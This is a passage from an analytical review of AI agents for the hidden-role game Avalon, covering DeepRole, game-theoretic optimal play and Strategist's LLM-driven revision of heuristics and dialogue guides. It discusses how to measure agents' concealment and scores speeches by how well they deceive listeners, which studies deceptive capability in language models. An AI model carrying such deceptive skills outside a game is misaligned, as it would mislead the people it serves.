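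They also let people play with DeepRole on ProAvalon.com and collected 2,189 games that mixed humans and agents. The table gives win rates for the fifth player in a group, with standard errors in brackets. For all-human and all-DeepRole groups, the rates are averaged over all five players.

| Other four players | Fifth player | Games | Overall | As Good | As Evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 1,500 | 46.9% (±0.6) | 34.4% (±0.7) | 65.6% (±0.9) |
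| DeepRole | Human | 1,451 | 38.8% (±1.3) | 25.6% (±1.5) | 57.8% (±2.0) |
| Humans | DeepRole | 80 | 60.0% (±5.5) | 51.4% (±8.2) | 67.4% (±7.1) |
| Humans | Human | 335 | 48.1% (±1.2) | 40.3% (±1.5) | 59.7% (±1.9) |

In a group with four DeepRole agents, a human won 8 percentage points less often than a fifth DeepRole agent did. This difference is far too large to be chance, but the human was at a disadvantage because the DeepRole agents could not read arguments.

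The comparison in which DeepRole played with four humans is fairer but rests on only 80 games. DeepRole happened to be Evil in 54% of them instead of the expected 40%, and Evil wins more often. Weighting the two sides by their expected shares lowers its win rate from 60.0% to 57.8%. Its lead over a human is then about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the result is encouraging but could be luck. All the humans knew which players were programs, and Serrino and colleagues had no measure of how skilled the humans were.

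When DeepRole played on the Good side with four humans, the probability it assigned to the true Evil pair rose quickly in games where three quests succeeded. In games where three quests failed, it often had not identified the pair. DeepRole infers roles by assuming that other players follow strategies like its own, which may explain some of these errors.

Two games that players discussed on YouTube suggest that DeepRole can hide its identity when it plays Merlin and can identify a human Merlin who plays carelessly. In one, DeepRole was Merlin and voted against teams with no Evil players on the last two quests, which annoyed a human Servant who had worked out the roles. The teams went ahead anyway and Good won. In the other, a human Merlin kept proposing teams with no Evil players, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, correctly named that player as Merlin. Two selected games don't show how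 often DeepRole does this.

DeepRole could not accuse anyone, claim a role or answer a question, and it ignored everything the humans wrote. Its Merlin could give hints only through votes and proposals. *CSP4SDG* (2025) uses some of the evidence DeepRole ignored to infer roles. It treats public events as hard constraints, much as DeepRole treats quest results, and conversational claims as soft constraints that may be false.

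### An equilibrium for secret teams

A team can be in an ordinary equilibrium while following a poor joint plan, so Carminati and colleagues define an equilibrium for whole teams. They split each player into two, one who acts if the player is Good and one who acts if the player is Evil. The others see what Charlie does but not which of the two Charlies did it. The value of the game is then:

the maximum, over Good's joint strategies, of the minimum, over Evil's replies, of Good's chance of winning

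Evil knows Good's whole strategy, including how Good players plan to communicate, before choosing its reply. This order is necessary because if Evil committed first, the Good players could all announce a long password that Evil hadn't prepared for, which would reveal the teams immediately.

The value also depends on who can hear what. Carminati and colleagues give an example in which one player is secretly an adversary and everyone picks heads or tails at the same time. Good wins only if all the choices match. With five players, Good's best chance is 1/16 if nobody can talk, and public talk doesn't help because the adversary hears everything. If players can also talk privately in pairs, the chance rises to 1/6.

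To solve Avalon, Carminati and colleagues assume that any two players can exchange private messages. The other players can see that someone has sent a message but cannot read it. The researchers also assume that the Evil players are a minority and act as one, which makes no difference in the versions of Avalon they solve.

Under these assumptions, Good can do as well as it could with a trusted mediator. Good players tell the mediator everything they know, the mediator recommends a move to each player, and Good players follow the recommendations. Evil players can lie to the mediator, but only by saying things a Good player might have said. The players can replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets them calculate the recommendations together without revealing their private information, as long as more than half of them follow the procedure.

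The game then has only two sides making decisions, the mediator and Evil, so CFR's guarantee applies again. Further simplifications reduce the game to 10^8 positions or fewer, which is small enough to solve exactly.

Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, shows that similar cryptographic tools also give the uninformed side a large advantage in Mafia with one Mafioso and one Detective.

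### The computed values

| Special roles | Players | Good completes three quests | Assassin then names Merlin | Good wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (The Resistance) | 5 | 30% | – | 30.0% |
| None (The Resistance) | 6 | 33% | – | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 5 | 100% | 33% | 66.7% |
| Merlin | 6 | 100% | 25% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, Mordred | 5 | 67% | 39% | 41.0% |
| Merlin, Mordred | 6 | 75% | 30% | 52.5% |
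| Merlin, two Mordreds | 5 | 50% | 44% | 27.8% |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 6 | 41% | 29% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Percival, Mordred, Morgana | 5 | 90% | 38% | 55.8% |

The first four values match those Paul Christiano worked out by hand in 2018. The six-player version of the last line-up, which Ellawela used, was too large to solve.

With an ordinary Merlin, Good always completes three quests and the Assassin can do no better than guess at random. Suppose Alice is Merlin. She privately reports to the mediator that Diana and Eve are Evil, and the mediator can then send Alice, Bob and Charlie on the three-person quests. Eve learns from this only who is Good, which she already knew. To identify Merlin, she would have to find out whose report produced the team.

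### What optimal play looks like

*Optimal Strategies for The Resistance*, a student report by Johansson from Princeton, gives a short solution to the five-player game without Merlin. The Good players pick two people at random to trust. They send this pair on both two-person quests and add each of the other three players in turn for the three-person quests. With probability 3/10, both trusted players are Good, in which case both two-person quests and one three-person quest succeed, which is enough to win.

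Evil's best reply is to play Success on two-person quests and Fail on three-person quests, while proposing and voting as Good players do. Good then needs one three-person team with no Evil players. There are ten possible three-person teams and Good gets three attempts, so Good wins 3/10 of the time, and neither side can improve on this.

Spies win 70% of games under optimal play, but the best bluffing spies in Whitehouse's search programs won 37.0% against opponents who drew inferences from moves. Johansson suggests that spies in such programs behave in ways that distinguish them from loyal players.

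Carminati and colleagues describe optimal play in one of the harder variants, where both Evil players are Mordreds, so Merlin doesn't know who is Evil. Merlin is still useful because the mediator can privately learn that a particular player is certainly Good. The two-person quests don't matter, so Good has three attempts to find an all-Good team of three.

Suppose Alice is Merlin. The mediator picks another player at random, say Bob, and sends Alice and Bob on every quest with a different third player each time. Bob acts as a decoy. Half the time the decoy is Good, and one of the three teams then has no Evil players. If the first team succeeds, the Assassin has a one-in-three chance of naming Merlin. If a later team succeeds, Merlin must be one of the two players who were on every team, so the chance is one in two. Good's overall chance of winning is:

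1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18, or 27.8%

Any three different teams that include Alice would be equally likely to include a clean team. But if the mediator sent Alice with Bob and Charlie and then with Diana and Eve, only Alice would be on both teams. The decoy therefore hides Merlin without making the quests less likely to succeed.

In these solutions, the Good players follow a fixed procedure in public. They all propose and vote for the same team, so an Evil player who votes differently is exposed. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same principle to The Traitors, where players vote to banish suspects. If the loyal players vote at random, the traitors can coordinate their votes without standing out. If everyone instead agrees to vote for the person on their left, a traitor has to comply or be exposed.

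### What this means for measuring concealment

In Johansson's solution, Evil players act exactly like Good players in every vote, every proposal and every two-person quest. An agent that plays Fail on the first quest and votes against good teams is much easier to detect. If training makes such an agent harder to detect, the training may only have corrected those mistakes.

More concealment isn't always better, though. Evil players who always play Success are very hard to detect but lose every quest. Good also accepts some exposure when it is worthwhile, because it has to use some of Merlin's information in ways that leave traces. With five players and one Mordred, the Assassin names Merlin 39% of the time after three successful quests, compared with 33% for a blind guess. A study that finds more concealment after training therefore needs to compare it with the amount that helps the agent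 win, since concealment that makes the agent lose games would be harder to explain as better play.

The computed values assume that players can send private messages, so they are an imperfect benchmark for agents whose conversation is public. Programs could in principle use public-key cryptography to send private messages over a public channel, but agents that argue in ordinary sentences do not. Carminati and colleagues leave open how to compute the values when all talk is public, and whether this is possible in finite time.

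The values set an upper limit on what Good can guarantee in public discussion, since Good players could always ignore private messages. In the six-player game with Merlin, this limit is 75%. If Good wins significantly more often than that, the Assassin must be guessing worse than chance, so the result reflects weak opponents as much as a strong Good team. A lower win rate is harder to interpret because it could come from poor play by Good or from the limits of public talk.

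Good won 40.3% of the all-human games on ProAvalon, where people could chat, compared with the computed 66.7%. The silent DeepRole groups won 34.4% as Good. If Merlin had no information and the others played the best strategy for The Resistance, Good would complete three quests 30% of the time and survive a blind guess at Merlin's identity two-thirds of the time, for a win rate of 20%. DeepRole therefore seems to benefit from Merlin's information without any conversation. The gap between DeepRole's 34.4% and the computed 66.7% can't be attributed to the lack of conversation alone, because the computed solution also assumes perfect coordination and lets the fifth proposal go ahead without a vote, while in DeepRole's version Evil wins after five rejections.

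## Improving a written strategy through self-play

DeepRole's networks learned to evaluate positions by training on 5.4 million randomly generated situations. In Strategist, a language model instead writes the value heuristic that the planner uses to evaluate positions, then revises it after self-play games. Strategist uses the same procedure to improve the agent's dialogue guides.

The heuristic takes a complete state of the game, including every player's role. The prompt forbids the model from running simulations inside the function because the planner calls it so often. The function returns each player's estimated chance of winning and the intermediate numbers behind the estimate, such as how many Evil players are on the team, so that the model can later look for the cause of a bad estimate.

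### The loop

The program keeps two records. The *strategy tree* holds every heuristic written so far, with its score, its self-play games and a link to the heuristic it came from. The *idea queue* holds suggested changes, such as adding a penalty for high-value cards left in the deck. For each idea, the program records how often it has tried the change and how much the change helped on average.

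The tree starts with a few seed heuristics. The program then repeats the following cycle a fixed number of times:

1. Pick a strategy from the tree, favouring high scores. In one version, the program picks at random between the two best.
2. Go through that strategy's self-play games and select the states where the heuristic's value differs most from the estimate that tree search produced.
3. Describe those states to the language model in words, with both estimates, the intermediate numbers, the move played and the final result.
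4. Ask the model what it concludes from these cases, then ask it for improvements (two, in the published prompt). Add them to the idea queue.
5. Pick a strategy and an idea, and ask the model to rewrite the strategy using that idea. Do this several times to get a batch of new strategies.
6. Play self-play games with the new strategies and their parents, and update the scores of both strategies and ideas.

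At the end, the program returns the strategies with the best scores.

Strategist makes one change to the function at a time, as in a controlled experiment. If the model instead rewrites the whole function in one step after reading the feedback, it tends to change everything at once, and nobody can tell which change made the difference. Strategist can also reuse an idea that has worked, since a penalty or bonus that helps one heuristic will often fit into another.

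### What the model learns from a disagreement

The program ranks states by the squared gap between the two estimates. Suppose the heuristic gives Good an 80% chance of winning when Charlie proposes a team with no Evil players, but the search lowers this to 50% because the others will probably reject the team. The squared gap is 0.3², or 0.09. A state with estimates of 60% and 55% has a squared gap of only 0.0025, so the first state is much more likely to reach the model.

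A search estimate averages many continuations, so it is steadier than the result of one game. The model is therefore prompted to make its heuristic match the search estimates rather than the actual results. But the search uses the same heuristic to score the positions where it stops. Comparing the heuristic's estimate with the search's can reveal a mistake that becomes visible a few moves later, but not one that affects all those positions equally, because it distorts both estimates by the same amount.

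A gap between the two estimates also doesn't show which one is wrong. One published feedback example comes from a finished game of GOPS, a bidding card game, which the first player won 9–6. The heuristic returned 3 and −3, the correct margin. The search returned 0 for both players, perhaps because it had no moves left to examine. The model received this example with instructions to bring its heuristic closer to the search result, although the heuristic was already right.

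### Scoring strategies and ideas

Since a heuristic returns values for every player, the planner can use it in any seat, and players in the same game can use different heuristics. Light and colleagues evaluate strategies by population-based self-play, in which the ten best play a round-robin and each is scored by its average result. All of them get the same amount of search. A strategy therefore has to do well with a variety of other strategies. Light and colleagues found that this gave more useful feedback than games against one fixed opponent.

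An idea's score is its average gain, meaning how much it has raised the win rate of the strategies it changed. If the program has already tried the idea n times, it updates the score like this:

new idea score = [n × old idea score + (new strategy's win rate − parent's win rate)] ÷ (n + 1)

For example, suppose an idea has gained 0.05 on average over two trials, and the program now uses it to turn a heuristic that wins 50% of the time into one that wins 58%. The idea's new score is (2 × 0.05 + 0.08) ÷ 3 = 0.06.

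The parent plays in the same batch of games as the new strategy, so a change in the general standard of play affects both and mostly cancels out of the difference in their win rates. Strategy scores from different cycles aren't directly comparable unless the program makes the old strategies play again. A 60% win rate against the weak heuristics of an early cycle may reflect worse play than a 50% win rate against later ones.

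To choose the next idea, the program uses an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), which adds a bonus for ideas it has rarely tried:

UCB = average gain + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here, n is the number of times the program has tried this idea, N is the total number of trials across all ideas, and c sets how strongly the rule favours ideas the program has tried less often. The table shows an invented example with c = 0.1 and N = 9.

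| Idea | Trials | Average gain | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the Evil players on the team | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Take rejected proposals into account | 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Give later quests more weight | 2 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The idea about rejected proposals is tried next, although its average gain is only a third of the highest average. If its second trial lowers the win rate by 0.04, its average falls to −0.01 and its UCB to about 0.10, which leaves the idea about counting Evil players with the highest UCB. For a new idea, n is zero and the formula divides by zero, so programs usually try the new idea first.

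In the published pseudocode, the program picks an idea at random, using a softmax function to convert scores into probabilities so that higher-scoring ideas are more likely to be picked. Without rescaling, an idea that scores 0.17 would be only about 5% more likely to be picked than one that scores 0.12. The program follows the ranking closely only if the scores are rescaled to amplify such differences.

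### How much of a score is luck

Light and colleagues acknowledge that individual runs of their method vary a great deal, because both the other players and the language model's varying output add noise. They suggest playing more games against more varied opponents. To make their comparisons fairer, they started every method from the same seed functions and collected strategies from several runs.

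One experiment used 160 games of Avalon per run, which makes 800 seats with five players a game. If a run produces 24 strategies, as in another experiment from the same paper, each strategy gets about 33 seats. For a strategy that really wins half the time, the measured win rate would then have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even if every seat were an independent trial. The real error is larger because teammates win and lose together.

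An idea's gain is the difference between two such win rates, so one trial has a standard error of about 12 points. The leading idea in the table gained an average of 6 points over six trials, with a standard error of 5, so it might have no effect. For a gain of 5 points to be two standard errors above zero, the program would need about 800 seats for each of the two strategies. Comparing a single pair would therefore take twice the budget of the whole run.

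Choosing the strategies with the best scores magnifies the effect of luck. If all 24 strategies were equally good, the luckiest would still appear to have a win rate about 17 percentage points above average, and the program would probably build on it. Light and colleagues avoid reporting such inflated scores by having the finished strategies play new games against one another.

### One Avalon heuristic before and after revision

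Light and colleagues show an Avalon heuristic before and after one round of revision. The idea was to calculate the chance of winning in a more nuanced way, for example by considering how many Good and Evil players are on the team. The table gives the revised function's estimates.

| Phase | Estimated chance that Good wins |
|---|---|
| Proposing a team | 90% after three successful quests, 10% after three failed ones, otherwise 50% |
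| Voting on the team | 80% if the team has no Evil players, otherwise 20% |
| Playing quest cards | 90% if more quests have succeeded than failed, otherwise 10% |
| The Assassin's guess | 10% if the Assassin was on the last quest team, otherwise 90% |

The older function, which Light and colleagues also show on their project page, gives the same estimates as the newer one in every phase. The model rearranged the code, changed the intermediate numbers and removed a check that Merlin and the Assassin were in the game. Any difference in win rate between the two versions would be due to chance, though the new intermediate numbers might help the model with later revisions.

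Some of the estimates are also poor. Before any quest has been completed, the function gives Good a 10% chance of winning if the players approve a team, but 50% if they reject it and go back to proposing. A Good player who looked only one move ahead would therefore reject every team for the first quest. The function also returns 50% whenever a leader is about to propose a team, even if Good leads or trails by two quests to none. The planner has to search further ahead to make up for such errors.

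The rule for the Assassin's guess doesn't depend on whether the Assassin has recognised Merlin. The function looks up which player is Merlin but doesn't use this in its estimate. Suppose two quests have succeeded, none has failed, and Eve, the Assassin, is on the next team. If she plays Fail, the game goes on and the function gives Evil a 50% chance of winning. If she plays Success, Good completes its third quest, Eve has to guess, and the function gives Evil a 90% chance because she was on the team. Until the search has simulated enough guesses to correct this figure, Eve will prefer to play Success, even if she has no idea who Merlin is and would be right only one time in three. She does this because the function overvalues her position, though an observer might think she was skilfully hiding her allegiance.

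The function does not reward Alice for hiding that she is Merlin. It uses the roles, the current team and the quest results, but not who proposed or voted for each team, so it cannot estimate how obvious her role has become. The feedback step is unlikely to fix this, because Alice's search in effect treats Eve as already knowing who Merlin is. It would therefore lower Good's estimated chances equally whether Merlin is careful or careless.

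Self-play does reward secrecy to some extent. A heuristic that made Merlin harder to spot would win more complete games, at least against Assassins who draw conclusions from votes. But the model has to propose such a change, and the gain has to be visible in a very noisy score. Later heuristics may handle the Assassin's guess better, but a higher win rate alone is not evidence that a revised heuristic hides roles better in its moves.

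### Rewriting advice without testing it

*LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (Lan, Hu et al., 2023) used a simpler loop in six-player Avalon with Percival and Morgana. The agents run on GPT-3.5 and start with a line or two of written advice for each role. Morgana's advice is to pretend to be a loyal Servant, volunteer for quests and make them fail.

After each game, the model reads a summary of the game, including everyone's role, and makes three suggestions for the role it is working on. The suggestions must refer to roles rather than particular players, so that they still apply when players change roles. The model then rewrites the advice in at most two sentences. In response to a separate prompt, it updates its notes on how the other roles behave.

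The model replaces the old advice without testing whether the new advice is better. If Alice plays Merlin well and loses to a lucky guess, the model may rewrite advice that was working. In Strategist, the old version would stay in the tree, and the program could return to it if the new one scored badly.

Lan and colleagues tested their agents against agents that other researchers had designed for Werewolf, playing ten games as Good and ten as Evil. Their agents won nine games as Good and all ten as Evil. Without strategy learning, they won five as Good and six as Evil. The games weren't independent, because the advice carried over from one to the next. If they had been, a difference as large as 19 wins against 11 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

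Further tests in the appendix, also of ten games each, suggest the opposite. The full agent won 80% of its games as Evil when both sides learned between games, and 90% when neither did. A single game changes these figures by 10 points, so the tests don't establish whether rewriting the advice helped.

Learning also changed how the agents treated each other. Lan and colleagues had ChatGPT classify each player's attitude to the others as trusting, distrustful or mixed. Evil players without learning confronted others too much, while those with learning cooperated more, as players trying to blend in would. But this doesn't seem to have made Good players less suspicious of them, because Good players with learning confronted likely enemies more and likely teammates less.

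### Comparison with other ways of revising

Light and colleagues compared Strategist with four other methods of choosing what to revise. The simplest, line search, always revises the latest version, much like the loop of Lan and colleagues. All five methods used GPT-3.5, the same seed functions and the same kind of self-play feedback, and each generated 40 strategies for GOPS and 24 for Avalon. Nine functions from each method then played against one another.

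| Method | What it revises | GOPS, points ahead of opponents | Avalon, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | The latest strategy | −0.47 ± 0.74 | 0.54 ± 0.11 |
| Greedy search | The best of the latest batch | −0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| Best-first search | Several of the best so far | 0.09 ± 0.67 | 0.50 ± 0.09 |
| Best-first search with thought | The same, after the model has reflected and proposed ideas | −0.48 ± 0.38 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
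| Strategist | A high-scoring strategy, using an idea from the queue | 1.5 ± 0.99 | 0.59 ± 0.11 |

The scores are medians, and the figure after each ± is half the interquartile range (the range covering the middle half of the scores). In Avalon, the middle half of Strategist's scores runs from roughly 48% to 70%, and the runner-up's range of roughly 49% to 62% falls entirely within it. If the nine functions from each method were independent and their scores followed a normal distribution, Strategist's 4-point lead would be about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a lead is weaker still because functions from the same run share ancestors and so aren't independent.

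The runner-up also reflects and proposes ideas before it revises, but it doesn't queue ideas and test them one at a time. Even line search was only 5 points behind. The Avalon result therefore gives little evidence that the idea queue, the most distinctive part of Strategist's loop, helps.

The evidence from GOPS is better. Strategist's lead over best-first search there is nearly twice its standard error by the same calculation, and Strategist stayed ahead when Light and colleagues compared the methods at equal amounts of generated text. GOPS has two players and no hidden roles, so its scores are probably less noisy, which should help a loop that depends on comparing small gains.

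### Comparison with trained networks

In the abstract of the ICLR 2025 version, Light and colleagues write that Strategist's agents outperform traditional reinforcement learning models. They compared Strategist with adapted versions of DeepRole and of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which combines tree search with a neural network that evaluates positions. They ran each method ten times, took the best strategy from each run and had those strategies play 1,024 games.

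| Game | Rival | Rival's result | Strategist's result | Self-play games per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon | Adapted AlphaGo | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 0.11 | 160 |
| Avalon | Adapted DeepRole | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.44 ± 0.08 | 160 |
| GOPS | Adapted AlphaGo | −0.39 ± 0.71 | 0.33 ± 1.21 | 320 |
| GOPS | Adapted DeepRole | −0.56 ± 0.57 | 1.14 ± 0.30 | 320 |

The ranges in Avalon also overlap. How much this matters depends on what the ± figures mean, which the caption doesn't explain. If they are standard deviations over ten strategies, Strategist leads AlphaGo by about 1.6 standard errors and DeepRole by about 2.4, so its lead over DeepRole is fairly convincing. If they are standard errors, neither lead is convincing.

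The small number of training games is a more serious limitation. A network that starts from random weights can't learn much about Avalon from 160 games. Serrino and colleagues trained the original DeepRole on millions of situations. In an appendix, Light and colleagues train a value network on 600 games and find that it improves with more data. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can approach the true values with enough data, enough training and a large enough network.

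The experiment shows that Strategist needs very little game data. Its language model received about 60 positions per run, while the networks trained on about 24,000. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of text, which may well have included discussions of Avalon, and the networks had no such prior training. The experiment suggests that asking a language model to write a heuristic works better than training a small network when only a few hundred games are available. It doesn't show that Strategist would beat DeepRole as Serrino and colleagues built it.

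The win rates in the AlphaGo comparison are puzzlingly low. Light and colleagues describe training the network for five-player Avalon, where at least two players win every game, so the average win rate over all seats can't be below 40%. Yet both kinds of agent in the comparison are below that. The figures may cover only some roles, or come from games with more players. With six players the lowest possible average is 33%, and a rate of 38% or less for everyone would mean that Good won at most 14% of the games. In that case, Evil either sabotaged quests with little difficulty or nearly always identified Merlin, and both kinds of agent played Good badly.

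GPT-3.5 is also very weak by current standards. In GOPS, Light and colleagues got similar results with GPT-4, so the method didn't seem to depend much on the model at the time. A current model might write a much better heuristic on its first attempt, which would leave less for the loop to improve. But it might also diagnose mistakes better and so improve the heuristic more in each cycle.

### Later systems

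Several later systems have a language model revise strategies after games, but few have been applied to Avalon. In *Agents of Change* (2025), agents playing a complex strategy game revise their code between games against a strong rule-based program. The program doesn't change, so a revision may only exploit patterns in how it plays.

*PolicyEvolve* (2025) instead keeps a population of policies, each written entirely as code by a language model. A new policy joins the pool only if it wins often enough against randomly chosen members. The pool is ranked with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which account for each opponent's strength, whereas Strategist's plain averages count a win over a weak opponent as much as a win over a strong one. Another module examines lost games together with the policy's code and suggests fixes.

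One aim of *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), in which a language model revises strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, is to reduce the noise in short tests. Its method replaces scores from a few games with longer, more reliable tests, adds each new champion to the pool of opponents, and gives more weight to the opponents that are hardest to beat. Strategist could adopt all three measures, though longer tests in Avalon would take a lot of computation if they included discussion.

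Agents can also learn about one another. Ellawela gives Avalon agents a memory that lasts across games, so they can notice that a player is aggressive when Evil and cautious when Good. This knowledge helps only while the same group keeps playing together, which is why Lan and colleagues kept players' names out of their advice.

COS-PLAY is the recent method most similar to Strategist's loop in Avalon. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on six games in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*. One agent plays using written skills from a shared bank. Each skill has a summary, the conditions for using it, a plan, signs that it has succeeded or should be abandoned, and a list of the changes it should cause in the game. After each game, a second agent divides the record into segments, matches them to skills, and then refines, merges, splits or removes skills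 as needed.

COS-PLAY judges a skill by how often it has its expected effects, which differs from how Strategist judges an idea. In an example from the negotiation game Diplomacy, a skill for scouting borders and probing neighbours' intentions had its expected effects in 26 of 28 cases, so it stayed in the skill bank. This check is much less noisy than a win rate because the program can make it several times in a single game. However, a skill can reliably do what its description promises without helping the player win.

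Wu and colleagues report that a model with only 8 billion parameters achieved an average gain of 25.1% over four leading language models in single-player games. They say only that it remains competitive in the multiplayer social games. They also train the weights of both agents while the skills change, so the overall results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the written skills.

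## Improving what the agent says

Strategist's value heuristic ignores conversation, so improving it doesn't improve what the agent says. Searching over speeches the way the planner searches over moves would take far too long. If a program considered only 20 candidate speeches each time a player spoke, one round of discussion among five players would have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, versions, and a language model would have to read each one to judge its effect.

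A program can also learn to talk by imitating people. Meta's program for Diplomacy learned from records of human games, but Light and colleagues point out that such records may not exist for other games. Speech in Avalon is hard to grade because a speaker has several goals at once. For example, Merlin, which Light and colleagues call the hardest role, has to look Good to the Servants without looking like Merlin to the Assassin.

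### From an intended move to a speech

Once the planner has picked a move, the language model fills in a private worksheet, or dialogue guide, for its role. The worksheet contains questions about the state of the game and instructions to draft a sentence or two for a particular purpose. The model then combines its answers into a speech, using a final prompt that includes a reminder that every player will hear it.

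The program improves the guide through the same loop it uses for the value heuristic, including the idea queue, so it compares a couple of dozen guides instead of millions of speeches.

Light and colleagues print the worksheet and the speech for the earlier example, in which Merlin is Player 0 and wants a team of Players 0 and 1. There are five players, and Players 2 and 4 are Evil. Player 1, a Servant, is the leader for the first quest, and nobody has voted yet. So far, Player 1 has suggested a team of Players 1 and 4, Player 2 has suggested Players 1 and 2, and Player 3 has suggested Players 1 and 3. Player 4 has backed Player 2's suggestion.

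| Question in the guide | Merlin's private answer |
|---|---|
| Whom do you suspect, and why? | Players 2 and 4, because both favoured the same team |
| Draft a subtle statement that casts doubt on them | Certain players are pushing hard for one team |
| Who is the leader, and whom would you suggest? | Player 1 is the leader; Players 0 and 1 should go |
| Draft a subtle suggestion to the leader | That team would bring diverse skills and viewpoints |
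| What do the voting patterns indicate? | Players 1 and 2 may be coordinating, and Player 3 wants a place on the quest |
| Draft a statement that shares this subtly | The pattern may reveal alliances in the group |

The first question helps most to hide Merlin's role. Merlin knows from the start of the game who is Evil, and asking "why" makes the model find a reason that a Servant could have given.

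Merlin's speech is poor. He refers to voting patterns before anyone has voted. He hints that Players 1 and 2 are working together, although they suggested different teams, and treats Player 3's wish to join the quest as suspicious while asking to join it himself. He never names Player 4, and two of the three players he casts doubt on are Servants, including the leader whose support he needs.

Merlin also says that his team would "help me subtly guide the decision towards my preferred team". The model copied this private aim from the worksheet into the speech. An alert Assassin would notice it, since guiding others subtly is Merlin's job. The model was GPT-3.5, and a current one would be much less likely to make this mistake, but any agent that builds its speech from private notes has to avoid disclosing them.

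### Scoring a speech by its effect on listeners

A win depends on much more than one speech, so Light and colleagues score a guide by how its speeches change the listeners' suspicions:

1. Simulate a game with the initial guides and save the points at which a player had to speak. Each saved *scenario* contains the state of the game, the speaker's private information and the intended move.
2. Pick some scenarios, restore the discussion up to that point, and have the agent write a new speech using the guide under test.
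3. Have agents in the other seats read the speech. Good players say how it changed the chance that each player is Evil, and Evil players say how it changed the chance that each player is Merlin.
4. Convert the answers to numbers from −2 ("decreased significantly") to +2 ("increased significantly"), then average the ratings of the speaker on each side.

For Merlin, the score is the smaller of the two averages. Light and colleagues explain that Merlin wants to keep both suspicions low. But a higher number means more suspicion, so their formula as printed gives the best scores to speeches that make everyone more suspicious. For the formula to match its stated purpose, both signs have to be reversed:

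Merlin's score = the smaller of (−average change in Evil players' belief that he is Merlin) and (−average change in Good players' belief that he is Evil)

Suppose Alice, as Merlin, tries two speeches. Diana and Eve are Evil, and Bob and Charlie are Servants.

| Alice's speech | Diana and Eve: is she Merlin? | Bob and Charlie: is she Evil? | Score as printed | Score with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
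| Guarded | −1 and 0, average −0.5 | −1 and −1, average −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Reckless | +2 and +1, average 1.5 | +1 and 0, average 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The formula as printed ranks the reckless speech above the guarded one, and reversing its signs reverses that ranking. The code presumably uses the reversed signs, since the finished agents would otherwise have learned to give away their roles, and people rated them as good at concealment.

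Taking the minimum prevents Alice from offsetting the harm of revealing herself as Merlin by gaining Bob and Charlie's trust. If she announced that Diana and Eve were Evil, Bob and Charlie might each rate her −2 for being Evil, while Diana and Eve might each rate her +2 for being Merlin. Reversing the signs gives 2 and −2. Their minimum is −2, whereas their average is 0, which would suggest that the speech had done no harm.

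The score doesn't measure whether Merlin's hints achieve their purpose, which is to get the intended team approved and make the Servants suspect the right people. Alice could score well with pleasant remarks about unity, and Good would gain nothing from her knowledge. Nobody responds to the new speech either, so the score doesn't penalize a claim that sounds fine but that she couldn't defend under questioning.

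Light and colleagues give no formula for the Assassin. The natural choice would be the Good players' average with its sign reversed, since the other Evil player already knows who the Assassin is. The Assassin's score would then depend only on the Good players, and it would not measure how well he does his other task, finding Merlin.

### Results for Merlin and the Assassin

Light and colleagues compared Strategist with the same four revision methods they used for value heuristics. The table gives the median for each method, with half the interquartile range after the ±.

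| Method | Merlin guides | Assassin guides |
|---|---|---|
| Line search | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 1.83 ± 0.25 |
| Greedy search | 0.62 ± 0.13 | 1.81 ± 0.06 |
| Best-first search | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 1.82 ± 0.06 |
| Best-first search with thought | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 1.89 ± 0.06 |
| Strategist | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 1.98 ± 0.04 |

The seed guide scored −0.875, so speeches written with it made at least one side more suspicious. The table's caption describes its figures as improvements, so they could be either final scores or gains over the seed. If they are final scores, Merlin's guides rose from −0.875 to 0.88. If they are gains, the best Merlin guides ended at about zero, and their speeches left suspicion roughly unchanged. That would still be better for Merlin than before, but a much smaller achievement than lowering suspicion.

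Strategist's lead is better supported for Merlin than for Avalon heuristics. Strategist is ahead of greedy search by 0.26, which is nearly three times the standard error if each method's nine guides are treated as independent. But guides from the same run share ancestors, as the heuristics do, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The scores may also be based on very few speeches. Light and colleagues collected feedback from four rounds of discussion at each step. With two listeners on each side, an average over four speeches can only take values 0.125 apart, and all the Merlin figures are close to such values.

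For the Assassin, every method scored above 1.8. If these are final scores, nearly every listener became much less suspicious whichever method produced the guide, and the maximum of 2 left Strategist little room to do better than the others. If they are gains and the same seed score applies, the final scores run from about 0.9 to 1.1, and the methods are still very close together. The scores may be high more because the listeners were easy to fool than because the Assassins were skilful.

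### What came from the prompt and what the loop added

The prompt used to generate guides already contains a sample worksheet with three pairs of questions. The pairs cover the player most suspicious of the speaker, the quest leader, and the speaker's strongest supporter. For each pair, the agent has to identify the player and write something to say to them. The rules prompt also includes the advice that Merlin should not reveal himself and that players should lie when it helps them.

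| Instruction | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Answer the player who suspects you | The sample worksheet |
| Persuade the leader | The sample worksheet, and the Merlin guides in a subtler form |
| Win over a supportive player | The sample worksheet, then again in revised Merlin guides and the Assassin guide |
| Cast doubt without accusing anyone directly | The shortest Merlin guide that Light and colleagues print |
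| Comment on votes without giving away your role | The same guide |
| Rate your suspicion of each player and say how you will treat them | Added to a Merlin guide by the loop |
| Point out inconsistent voting | Added to a Merlin guide by the loop |
| Challenge a player who understands more than a Servant should | The generated Assassin guide |
| Agree with whoever has most influence over teams | The generated Assassin guide |

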